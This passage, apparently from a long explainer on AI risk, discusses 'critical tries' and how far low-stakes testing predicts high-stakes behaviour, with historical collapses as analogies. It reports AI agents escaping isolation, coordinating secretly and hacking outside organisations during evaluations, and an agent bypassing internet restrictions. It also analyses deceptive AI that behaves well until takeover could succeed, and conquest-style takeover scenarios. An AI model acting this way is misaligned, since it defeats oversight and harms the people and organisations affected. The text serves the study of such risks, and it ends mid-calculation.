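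A naturalist might use the butterflies she has caught to estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a species she has not yet seen. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can make the proportional error in this estimate reliably small for every possible population. The true chance might be many times smaller or larger than her estimate, unless she can assume something about how common the rare species are. This holds even if every butterfly comes independently from the same population, which is more than people can assume when they test a technology at low stakes and then use it at high stakes.

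### Two spacecraft and the Maginot Line

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that experience with weaker AI systems will not be enough to make artificial superintelligence (ASI) safe. ASI is a hypothetical machine vastly more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky has long warned that such a machine could kill everyone, and he thinks humanity will get only one real attempt at building it. He uses three historical cases to show that engineers and generals can prepare for an attempt they cannot repeat and still fail.

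Viking 1's engineers knew that nobody could reach the lander on Mars, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had worked for six years, they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that the radio link reduced the problem of inaccessibility but did not remove it, because the engineers could not repair a fault in the link itself. Developers who plan to retrain or switch off a misbehaving AI system rely on a similar link.

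Viking 1 had sent back six years of data by then, so its repair mechanism was hardly a failure. But a late error is worse when the stakes are higher. A space agency keeps the data after losing a probe, but a society that permanently lost control of its machines after six years would have gained little from those years.

NASA's $813 million Mars Observer probe failed despite careful testing. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to Yudkowsky, the most likely cause was that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes and an excellent understanding of the physics. It could test parts in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but it could not test them for eleven months without gravity. Yudkowsky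 accepts that the mission would have failed much sooner without this experience and understanding.

With the Maginot Line, experience produced false confidence. France began building these border fortifications in 1929, and Yudkowsky thinks they would easily have stopped the German army of the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell with no chance to extend the line and fight the campaign again.

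Yudkowsky also uses the war to answer people who say that AI developers will have many attempts because they will build many systems. French soldiers fought many battles and could lose one without losing the war, but France had only one chance to win the campaign. He calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that a whole project is forgiving because some of its parts are. The invasion was also gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but France did not have time to learn from the first battalions and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

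These cases show that lessons can fail to carry over, but not how often they fail, because Yudkowsky chose them for their outcomes. He says that space probes succeed more often than not. The French case is also partly about commanders not acting on evidence they had before the decisive attempt. As he mentions, some French war games had correctly suggested that Germany might get through the Ardennes.

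### What people can learn beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument. Christiano agreed that developers must get alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour what people intend) right on the first critical try, but he argued that they could learn from experiments and failures before it. They could study small versions of the problem and see which methods work, as researchers in other fields do. He thought the main difficulty was institutional, because nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds a more powerful system. The company may therefore go ahead without knowing whether its experiments were relevant.

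Yudkowsky says he never claimed that people should ignore experiments and rely on pure theory. He and Christiano therefore agree that there will be a critical try and that earlier work teaches people something about it, but they disagree about whether that work can teach them enough.

The same question came up in the debate over Boaz Barak's "non-review" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One reply to the book's argument was that the safe and unsafe regimes may be alike in the respects that matter. Every new bridge differs from earlier ones, but engineers can still use what they know about steel if the new bridge loads its steel in a similar way. On this view, critics of experimentation have to show that a superintelligent system would differ in a way that would keep the particular lesson developers want to use from applying.

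In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives the Moon landing as an example of success at the first attempt. He attributes this success to people having worked in lower-stakes settings similar enough to the real one to become suitably confident. In May 1969, for instance, two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed the mission in orbit around the Moon and flew most of the way down to the surface.

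Yudkowsky answers that aerospace engineers start from ideas that should work according to well-understood physics, and go to great lengths to prevent surprises. He says they would refuse to use the same procedures to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. He thinks developers understand the inside of an AI system less well than biologists understand ageing. If he is right, developers cannot tell which rehearsals resemble the real attempt, and a successful rehearsal should give them less confidence than Apollo 10 gave NASA.

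A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the disagreement had to be about how much experience carries over, since both sides accept that some lessons will and others will not. The essay contains no argument that could settle how much. Historical analogies are not well suited to settling it either, because the ways a vacuum chamber differs from its high-stakes counterpart are unrelated to the ways a small AI system differs from its own.

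### What makes a try critical?

Having only one chance is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely, though the phrase "critical try" can make ordinary actions sound alarming. Carlsmith points out that an action is a critical try relative to any assumption whose falsehood would lead to a critical failure. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try relative to the assumption that it contains no deadly poison. That person could not learn from being wrong, but nobody worries because poison is very unlikely.

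According to Carlsmith, the assumption at stake in AI alignment is that an AI agent with a decisive strategic advantage will choose well. He defines this advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. Once an agent has this ability, people's safety depends on what it chooses to do, because they can no longer rely on its being too weak. The first time an agent has this ability is a critical try relative to that assumption. Developers may not know that it is happening. If they get through it, they may face others as later systems become more powerful.

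The advantage need not belong to a single agent. Carlsmith distinguishes four cases and considers how people might prevent each while still using very capable AI.

| Kind of decisive advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from other AI agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one agent |
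| Coordination | A set of agents agree to try together | Depend less on AI agents to restrain one another, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | A set of agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Hard to prevent, since stopping coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | A set of agents seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

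The easiest case to avoid seems to be one where a single AI system could take over alone, and Carlsmith thinks people should aim to ensure this never arises. But people might need other powerful AI agents to hold each system back, and those agents might then be able to take over together. This isn't inevitable, because the agents might have no private way to communicate, and people could also use simpler tools or stronger defences. Still, Carlsmith expects that if AI development continues unabated, some set of agents will probably become able to take over together.

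Correlation between failures matters because their effects can add up. If one agent escapes human control six months after another, people may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins, but they may not recover in time if the escapes are only a few days apart. Agents that never communicate could still act at about the same time if a war made power easier to seize, or if one agent's attempt encouraged the others.

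If nobody ever builds an agent or group of agents that could take over, there is no critical try relative to the agents' motives. Yudkowsky objects that having a plan to avoid ruin does not remove the danger, because everyone dies if the plan fails. Carlsmith's definition partly supports him, since relying on a balance of power is itself a critical try relative to the assumption that the balance will hold. But relying on that assumption instead of on the agents' motives could still be an improvement, because developers may find it easier to check whether agents can communicate secretly than to check what they would do if they could take over.

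### When good behaviour is weak evidence

Whether experience gained at lower stakes carries over depends on whether a system's behaviour when little is at stake predicts its behaviour when a great deal is. Conditions change between the test and the real attempt in engineering too, but an intelligent system, unlike a valve, might be able to tell which one it is in. Yudkowsky's analogy is that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they are fit to look after a billion, because a thief who can reason will return the ten dollars and wait. Any experiment that people are sure to survive uses an AI system that could not kill them, and a system that reasons correctly will work that out.

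A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that before any tests, developers think there is a 60% chance that a system would behave well at any stakes, a 20% chance that it would misbehave even when it could gain little, and a 20% chance that it would behave well only for as long as misbehaving could not succeed. A long run of clean tests practically rules out the system that misbehaves at low stakes. The chance of the patient system is then

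0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 25%.

If the patient system never fails a test, more tests of the same kind cannot reduce this figure, because a well-behaved system would also pass every time.

Now suppose that the patient system does slip, in one test out of every hundred. The probability that it passes 300 tests in a row is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so after 300 clean tests the chance that the system is patient is

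(0.2 × 0.049) / (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.049) ≈ 1.6%.

Low-stakes testing is very informative if a system hiding dangerous motives slips one time in a hundred, but useless against the danger that matters most if it never slips. Yudkowsky's argument implies that a system intelligent enough to take over would almost never slip. Those who expect lessons to carry over hope that dangerous motives will first appear in systems that hide them badly, so developers can study them and learn what to look for.

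Developers can try to make the tests more like the real attempt, for example by giving a weak system what looks like a genuine opportunity to misbehave. This helps only if the system believes the opportunity is real, and a more capable system may be harder to fool. Developers also have to assume that the slip rate they measure in today's systems will be similar in later ones. Carlsmith considers this part of the problem particularly important because AI systems might actively work against attempts to learn about their motives, a difficulty NASA did not face in going to the Moon.

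Bad behaviour at low stakes is easier to interpret than good behaviour, which a patient system has a reason to fake. Such a system usually has no reason to fake an early rebellion. If a system does something its developers believed it could not or would not do, they learn that they were wrong, even if they do not yet know what a stronger system would do.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in July 2026, when a large group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of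 them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. OpenAI therefore connected the attack with its own evaluation a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

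The details of this failure are more useful than a count of incidents. The evaluation relied on the false assumption that the agents were isolated. Carlsmith also suggests preventing coordination as one way to keep a group of agents from gaining a decisive advantage. These agents were nowhere near having one, but developers now know that they have to test isolation rather than assume it.

Another developer has had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Because two companies with different models made similar mistakes about what their test environments would contain, the cause is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI.

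OpenAI could respond because it survived. It paused part of its training for two weeks and began rewriting its safety rules, Axios reported in August (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). But on 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. Later that month, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

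This was the kind of trial and error Wildavsky defended, but it also shows how limited a repair can be. About ten weeks after the July attack, another agent got past another barrier. The later failure was smaller, but two events are too few to show a trend, and the agents had different tasks.

Developers also cannot assume that a failure rate will stay the same from one model to the next. In September, The Next Web described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In a full simulation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Since these are completed attacks, Astra may have been more inclined to attack, or merely better at it. Anyone who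 had used Sol's rate to predict Astra's would have underestimated it by a factor of more than four, even though both were OpenAI models in a low-stakes simulation.

The July attack could not show what a system would do if it knew it could take over. The agents appeared to be interested in a scoring system, and they left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct what they had done. A more capable system that wanted to avoid correction would have reason to leave less evidence, and people might not have a week to work out what had happened.

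## What can be learned from past cases of rapid collapse?

Some societies have collapsed within a few decades, and a few within two or three years. Their histories are the closest thing people have to a record of large failures that came too fast to correct. But the record is patchy, and people remember the most dramatic cases best. Most of the societies in it also had little in common with modern ones.

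### Collapse and decline

Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, defines collapse as a political process in which a society rapidly loses a significant part of an established level of social and political complexity. After a collapse, people do less specialised work, trade less, build fewer monuments and live under weaker or more local governments. "Established" means that the society had maintained that level, or had been developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore treats the end of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt to build an empire rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades at most, and Tainter classes slower or milder losses as weakness and decline.

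By this definition every collapse is quick, so finding out how often societies fall quickly requires a list of all societies that ended, not just those that collapsed, with the length of each decline. Rough lists of this kind suggest that most declines are slow. The essay *How Civilizations Fall* gives declines of about 150 years for the lowland Maya, 310 for the western Roman Empire and 550 for medieval Mesopotamia.

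These figures depend heavily on the start date chosen. The 310 years for Rome run from AD 166 to the removal of the last western emperor in 476. Counting from 376, when the Goths crossed the Danube, gives a century. Rome declined through a series of crises that each destroyed some of the empire's complexity and left it stable for a while at a lower level. A slow decline can therefore consist of several quick losses, and people living through one could not know whether another would follow.

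### How long states last

Historians can date the beginning and end of a state more easily than the start of its decline. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used beginning and end dates to study whether states become more fragile with age. They compared 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, drawn from the MOROS (Mortality of States) dataset, with 291 political units in Seshat, a historical databank.

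Their method, survival analysis, comes from medicine and engineering. It estimates the risk that something will end at each age, given that it has lasted until then. If the risk were 0.5% a year at every age, a 20-year-old state and a 200-year-old state would both have a 22% chance of ending within the next 50 years. An earlier study of 42 empires had found an "ageless" pattern like this. Scheffer and colleagues found instead that the risk rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. The co-author Luke Kemp reports in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which often end in quarrels over succession.

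The apparent safety of young states may come from gaps in the data. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that lasted only a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may also class it as an uprising, and much of the Seshat data comes from samples taken once a century, which can miss it entirely. Wand therefore assumed that the risk is constant, but that the chance of a state getting into the data rises with the time it lasted. The number of recorded states with a lifespan of t years is then proportional to

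e^(−at) × (1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the yearly risk of ending and b sets how quickly a state becomes likely to leave a record. If a and b are both 1/200, a state that lasts 20 years has a 9.5% chance of entering the data, and one that lasts 400 years has an 86% chance. The recorded lifespans then cluster around 139 years, even though the most common real lifespans are the shortest.

Wand's model fits the MOROS data almost exactly as well as the model with rising risk, and the Seshat data slightly less well. He does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, but if two such different explanations fit about equally well, the data cannot show whether the risk rises as states age. In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper also finds a constant risk in data that Kemp collected.

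Neither model measures how fast states fall, because both use only the age at which a state ended. That end may not have been a collapse. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that an entry may end with the loss of a society's institutions, or only with a coup that replaced one dynasty with another, and that the dates are often rough markers for changes that took decades. He left out 30 political units because he was unsure whether they were states or when they began and ended. These include the Maya, Minoan Crete and the Indus Valley civilisation, so several of the best-known collapses are missing from the largest dataset of state lifespans. People have to study particular cases to learn how a quick collapse works.

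### The eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC

In the thirteenth century BC, trade and diplomacy connected the Hittite Empire in Anatolia, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, Egypt, Cyprus and trading cities such as Ugarit on the Syrian coast. By the end of that century, a crisis had reached most of the region. By 1100 BC the old pattern of settlement and political organisation had gone, according to *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis*. The region therefore took about a century to change, but individual states fell much faster. The Hittite capital and Ugarit were in ruins or deserted within a few decades of the first serious shortages.

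Central administrations were weakening and food was short when seaborne raiders, whom historians call the Sea Peoples, attacked the coasts. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience* lists drought, migration, unstable trade and earthquakes as contributing causes of the collapse in Greece, and stresses that the climate did not change in the same way everywhere.

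A list of troubles does not explain a collapse. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, objects that societies had usually survived the same kinds of shock before. They had built their granaries and administrations partly to deal with shortages, so anyone who blames a shortage has to explain why it was worse than earlier ones. The Hittites may have faced an unusually long shortage. Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023), in *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, found evidence of an exceptional dry spell that lasted about three years, during a much longer shift towards a drier climate. A state that could cope with one or two failed harvests might not have survived a third.

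A ruler whose records showed only isolated bad harvests could easily have underestimated this danger. Suppose that one harvest in five fails and that the granaries hold enough for two bad years. If harvests are independent, the chance that any particular three in a row all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if drought gives each failure a 50% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, about six times as high.

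The people of Ugarit saw an attack coming. *The Sea Peoples, from Cuneiform Tablets to Carbon Dating* describes clay tablets from the city that record frantic and useless preparations against invasion. In one letter, Ugarit's king complained that enemy ships had already burned some of his towns while his troops were in Hittite territory and his ships were off the coast of Lycia. The surviving letters are about particular raids and grain cargoes, and there is no known letter in which the writer expected the whole network of states to fail.

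### The Aztec and Inca empires

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, surrendered in August 1521. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru. A year later he entered Cusco, the imperial capital, though an Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. The two empires had governed millions of people, and each lost its capital within about two years of serious contact with the Spanish.

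Neither emperor seems to have understood the danger in time. Moctezuma received Cortés in his capital as a guest. Atahualpa went to meet Pizarro with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, presumably because he thought such a small party could not threaten him. After his capture he paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and the Spaniards killed him anyway.

In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats these conquests as precedents for a takeover by AI. His third conqueror is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the 1500s and 1510s. Kokotajlo stresses that the conquerors controlled a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, quarrelled among themselves, and had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly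 so. He infers that an AI system might likewise take over without an enormous technological lead if it were somewhat better at strategy and diplomacy as well.

Critics of the essay replied that disease accounted for much of the Spaniards' success. Smallpox broke out in Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed many of its inhabitants, including Moctezuma's successor. In the Andes an epidemic, perhaps also smallpox, probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac several years before Pizarro marched inland. His sons then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won when the Spaniards reached him. Kokotajlo accepted part of this objection and added that such takeovers may be possible only in times of chaos. Albuquerque is the better precedent in this respect because he had no help from an epidemic. But he captured ports and shipping lanes, and the large states of India and Persia survived.

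Cortés also had tens of thousands of allied warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule, and the Spaniards were a small minority of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. One could describe the war as a revolt by the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects, with a few hundred foreigners among the rebels. Kokotajlo can answer that this makes the outcome more striking, since the foreigners ended up ruling their allies too. But it means that Cortés won by exploiting existing hostilities to recruit an army, not by defeating an empire with 500 men. He could not have recruited that army if the Aztecs' neighbours had stayed loyal or neutral. A defender who feared a similar takeover would pay as much attention to the intruder's possible allies as to its weapons.

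### The Soviet bloc, 1989–91

The opposition movement Solidarity won Poland's partly free elections in June 1989. By the end of the year, communist leaders had also fallen in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania, and Hungary was preparing for free elections. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, two and a half years after the Polish vote. The Soviet dissolution is a borderline case of collapse in Tainter's sense, because a central authority that had lasted for generations disappeared and its territory broke up, but cities, schools and most factories kept working.

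The economic trouble had been visible for years, yet hardly anyone expected the political end to come so soon. *Now Out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) cites a survey of East Germans on whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier. 5% said yes, 18% said they had expected it but not so quickly, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Kuran explains the surprise by the difference between what people want and what they say they want. People who dislike a government that punishes dissent often pretend to support it, so each underestimates how many others feel the same. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before that person will join.

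In Kuran's example, ten people have thresholds of

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%.

The person with a threshold of 0% protests alone, and 10% of the population is not enough to bring in anyone else. If a bad experience with the police then lowers one person's threshold from 20% to 10%, that person joins and the protest reaches 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20% joins next, raising it to 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. If that other person's threshold had been 30%, the same bad experience would have produced a protest of only two people.

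Before the change, an observer would have seen one protester in each society. Kuran argues that this is why revolutions surprise people but seem inevitable afterwards, when everyone has a reason to say they had always opposed the old government. A weakness of the model is that nobody can observe the thresholds, so someone can choose them to fit almost any revolution after it has happened. The model is better at showing that sudden change is possible in a society that looks calm than at explaining why the change came in 1989.

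In a related model, a state is least stable when its leaders seem most powerful. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) treats a state as a set of factions, each of which decides whether to accept the existing order or rebel at some loss to itself. In the model, small discontents usually do no harm, but they can suddenly bring the state down once enough political inequality has built up. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data and tested the model mainly by varying its assumptions, so it remains a hypothesis.

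### The Newfoundland cod fishery

The collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland was a smaller event than the fall of a state, but people measured it as it happened. Europeans had fished there for cod for about five centuries when the Canadian government closed the main fishery in July 1992. By then the stock had fallen to around 1% of its size in the early 1960s. Roughly 30,000 people lost their work. The government intended the closure to last two years but did not allow a regular commercial fishery again until 2024, and then only with a small quota.

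Government scientists had forecast that the cod stock would grow after Canada extended its control to 200 miles from the coast in 1977 and drove out most of the foreign fleets. During the 1980s, inshore fishers complained that cod were becoming scarcer and smaller. The scientists put more trust in their own assessments, which relied partly on how much fish the offshore trawlers caught per hour. This figure stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals and the crews kept getting better at finding them. In 1989 the scientists concluded that they had greatly overestimated the stock and recommended a much lower quota. Ministers cut the quota by less than advised, partly to protect jobs.

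An overestimate can destroy a fish stock even when the quota would be harmless if the estimate were right. Suppose scientists estimate that a cod stock is 1 million tonnes. Each year the stock grows by 20%, and the fleet then catches 200,000 tonnes. At the estimated size, growth would exactly replace the catch. If the stock is really only 700,000 tonnes, it falls as follows.

| Year | Stock after growth | Catch | Stock left | Share caught |
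|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 840 | 200 | 640 | 24% |
| 2 | 768 | 200 | 568 | 26% |
| 3 | 682 | 200 | 482 | 29% |
| 4 | 578 | 200 | 378 | 35% |
| 5 | 454 | 200 | 254 | 44% |
| 6 | 304 | 200 | 104 | 66% |

In the seventh year there are too few fish to fill the quota. The fleet does nothing different, but a fixed catch takes a larger share of a shrinking stock, so the decline speeds up. Anyone who watched only the catch would have seen no change for six years.

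Fisheries scientists have disagreed about how much the unusually cold water of the early 1990s contributed to the cod collapse. Cold water could have killed cod or slowed their growth, which would make overfishing only part of the cause. But scientists had overestimated the stock before the coldest years, and a larger stock would have been more likely to survive them.

### A collapse that probably did not happen

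The best-known cautionary example of collapse, on Rapa Nui (Easter Island), may never have happened. In the popular account, the inhabitants cut down their trees, ran short of food and fought one another, and most of the population died before the first Europeans arrived in 1722. Writers have often used the story as a parable about the Earth's limited resources.

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested whether Rapa Nui's population collapsed in the seventeenth century in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024). They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. If most of a population dies, later generations descend from a few survivors and so share more of their DNA, which geneticists can detect long afterwards. The genomes contained no sign of such a collapse. They fitted a small population that grew from settlement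 until the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off many of the islanders and epidemics killed most of the rest.

The claim of mass death at the centre of the Easter Island story is now very hard to defend, though the islanders certainly lost their forest. Fifteen genomes cannot rule out a small or brief fall in population, and DNA cannot show whether chiefs lost their power.

By then scholars had explained this collapse in several ways. Roman's survey of theories lists Easter Island under deforestation, a plague of rats, contact with Europeans and conflict between social classes. Contact with Europeans did eventually devastate the island, but the other explanations mostly concern the earlier crash. Each of them seemed plausible, which shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a collapse happened. People need independent evidence of the event before they draw a lesson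 from it, such as the tree rings, tablets and burned cities of the Bronze Age.

### Borrowing a frequency

One way to estimate the danger of a new technology from past collapses is to count how often societies have collapsed and assume that the same rate applies now. This requires a reference class, the set of past cases that count as comparable, and the estimate may depend more on the choice of class than on the evidence.

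If states that are 250 years old ended at a rate of 0.5% a year, a modern state of that age would have about a 5% chance of ending in the next decade. That figure would include coups and changes of dynasty as well as collapses. If the coups and dynastic changes made up four-fifths of the endings, the chance of collapse would be about 1%. Nobody knows the real proportion, because the MOROS dataset does not yet separate them from collapses. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the dataset, warns users about this.

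Scheffer and his colleagues also left out states founded or still in existence after 1800, partly because they thought the dynamics of states had changed. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer says that technology and international trade may make modern societies more stable, so the past pattern may not hold. Technology could just as easily make a collapse faster. Roman armies needed months to cross a continent, and no one before 1945 could destroy a city with a single bomb. The slowness of most past declines is therefore poor evidence that a decline caused by nuclear weapons, an engineered virus or advanced AI would be slow. It still gives some reason to doubt anyone who assumes without argument that the next disaster will be sudden, since many people in the past must also have thought their own dangers were unprecedented.

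The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott tried to estimate how long something will last without using comparable cases. His argument, as Roman describes it, assumes only that people are observing the thing at a random moment in its existence. There is then a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of its life is over, so that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Gott applied this to the human species and concluded with 95% confidence that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

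Roman finds a range of three orders of magnitude uninformative. The problem of choosing a reference class also returns. The nuclear age began 81 years ago, and the same reasoning gives it between 2 and about 3,200 more years. A person today is living in both human history and the nuclear age, and has to decide which to treat as observed at a random moment. People who say that a transition is about to happen dispute the assumption that the moment is random.

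Relying on famous cases makes these problems worse. Kokotajlo chose three expeditions that succeeded, but others failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived to reach Mexico. Even Cortés lost hundreds of men when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520. Like Yudkowsky's space probes, the conquests Kokotajlo describes show that something can happen but not how often, and he mostly claims only that it can happen.

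### Borrowing a mechanism

The other way to use a past case is to work out what caused the collapse and check whether the same conditions exist now. This can help when counting past outcomes would mislead. By early 1989, the authorities in the Soviet bloc had crushed the East German uprising of 1953, the Hungarian revolution of 1956, the Prague Spring of 1968 and Solidarity in 1981. After four failures in four challenges, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/6 chance of success. But each defeat had depended on Soviet troops or the fear of them, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government was making it increasingly clear that it would not send troops. A forecaster who understood why the earlier challenges had failed would have had good reason to discard the record.

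The conditions that led to the collapse of the cod fishery can also be looked for in other fields. Officials set the catch by an indicator, the indicator stayed high while the stock fell, and the fleet kept fishing at the rate the indicator seemed to justify. AI developers who decide what to release by counting clean safety tests would meet all three conditions if their systems hid worsening motives during the tests. Developers can check for these conditions without assuming that AI resembles a fishery in any other way.

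Knowing the mechanism of a past collapse, such as that of the cod fishery, does not tell people how likely a similar failure is in another industry. To estimate that, they need measurements of their own case or the judgement of specialists. People can also draw too many parallels with a past case. The Aztec collapse involved an epidemic, resentful subjects and an enemy with steel weapons. If only the resentful subjects have a counterpart today, someone who assumes that all three factors apply will overestimate the danger.

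### What recurs

Two mechanisms appear in most of the four cases, and attack from outside appears in only half of them.

| Case | From visible trouble to loss | Was the weakness hidden? | Did losses cause further losses? | Attack from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean | A few decades for single states | Partly, since stores were adequate for isolated bad years | Probably, through trade and migration | Yes |
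| Aztec and Inca empires | About one to two years | Partly, since subjects obeyed until they had a chance to rebel | Yes, as more allies joined the winning side | Yes |
| Soviet bloc | Two and a half years from the Polish elections | Yes, since people concealed their views | Yes, as each protest encouraged others | No |
| Newfoundland cod | About ten years from the fishers' complaints | Yes, since catch rates stayed high | Yes, as a fixed catch took a growing share | No |

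Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says droughts and other outside shocks are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society (quoted in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*). This describes the cod and the Soviet bloc well, and the Inca less well. Although civil war had weakened the Inca empire, an epidemic that killed the emperor and an army that captured his son were more than triggers. Among these cases, only those in the Americas involved epidemics on that scale. Not everyone missed the danger, since the Newfoundland fishers saw it years before the government did.

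The recurring pattern is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because these cases were chosen for how quickly they collapsed. A large system can hardly collapse quickly unless its losses add to one another, and people would usually have repaired a weakness they could see. A fairer test would include societies that had hidden weaknesses and survived. There must have been many, but historians have less reason to write about them. North Korea's government, for example, has punished dissent for longer than East Germany's did and is still in power.

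However common collapses are, these cases do support checking the usual indicator against an independent one and treating a gap between them as a warning. In both of the best-documented examples, people's behaviour kept the usual indicator looking good. Trawler crews went where the fish were, and East Germans told officials what was safe to say. Canadian research vessels sampled the sea at randomly chosen places, and their estimates of the cod stock were lower than those based on trawlers' catch rates. For several years scientists settled on figures between the two, but the gap was a sign that catch rates no longer tracked the stock.

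## How can a risk be worked out from its causes instead of its record?

People who know how the cod fishery collapsed know what conditions to look for elsewhere, but not how likely those conditions are to end in disaster. Deductive risk analysis, which works back from a defined disaster to its causes, can estimate that probability without any record of the disaster. It requires a correct account of how the causes combine, especially whether the safeguards can fail together.

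### Building a fault tree

Suppose a company wants to grow an engineered microbe in a large outdoor tank. Nobody has grown this organism outdoors before, so there are no accidents to count. The analyst begins by defining the disaster precisely: "The microbe spreads in the wild and nobody can remove it." A vaguer definition, such as "Something goes wrong with the microbe," would include harmless spills.

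The analyst then asks what would be enough to cause this. The microbe has to escape, the sensors around the site have to miss it while it is still easy to stop, and a later clean-up has to fail. The disaster needs all three events, so the analyst joins them with an AND. The analyst breaks down each event in the same way. The microbe could escape through a leak or on a worker's boots, and either would be enough, so the analyst joins those two with an OR. The result is a diagram called a fault tree, which ends in events simple enough for someone to measure or judge how often they happen, such as a crack in the tank wall.

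The analyst can use the tree to find the smallest combinations of events that would cause the disaster, which engineers call minimal cut sets. This tree has two. Both require the sensors to miss the problem and the clean-up to fail, but one also requires a leak and the other contaminated boots. Washing the boots would remove only the second combination, while better sensors would make both less likely.

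The last step is to put in probabilities. If the chance of a leak over the life of the project is 6% and the chance of an escape on someone's boots is 4%, the chance of at least one of them is

1 − (0.94 × 0.96) = 0.0976,

or about 0.1. Adding 6% and 4% gives nearly the same answer because both are small. For an AND, the analyst multiplies. If the sensors miss one escape in five and the clean-up fails one time in ten, the chance that the microbe spreads for good is

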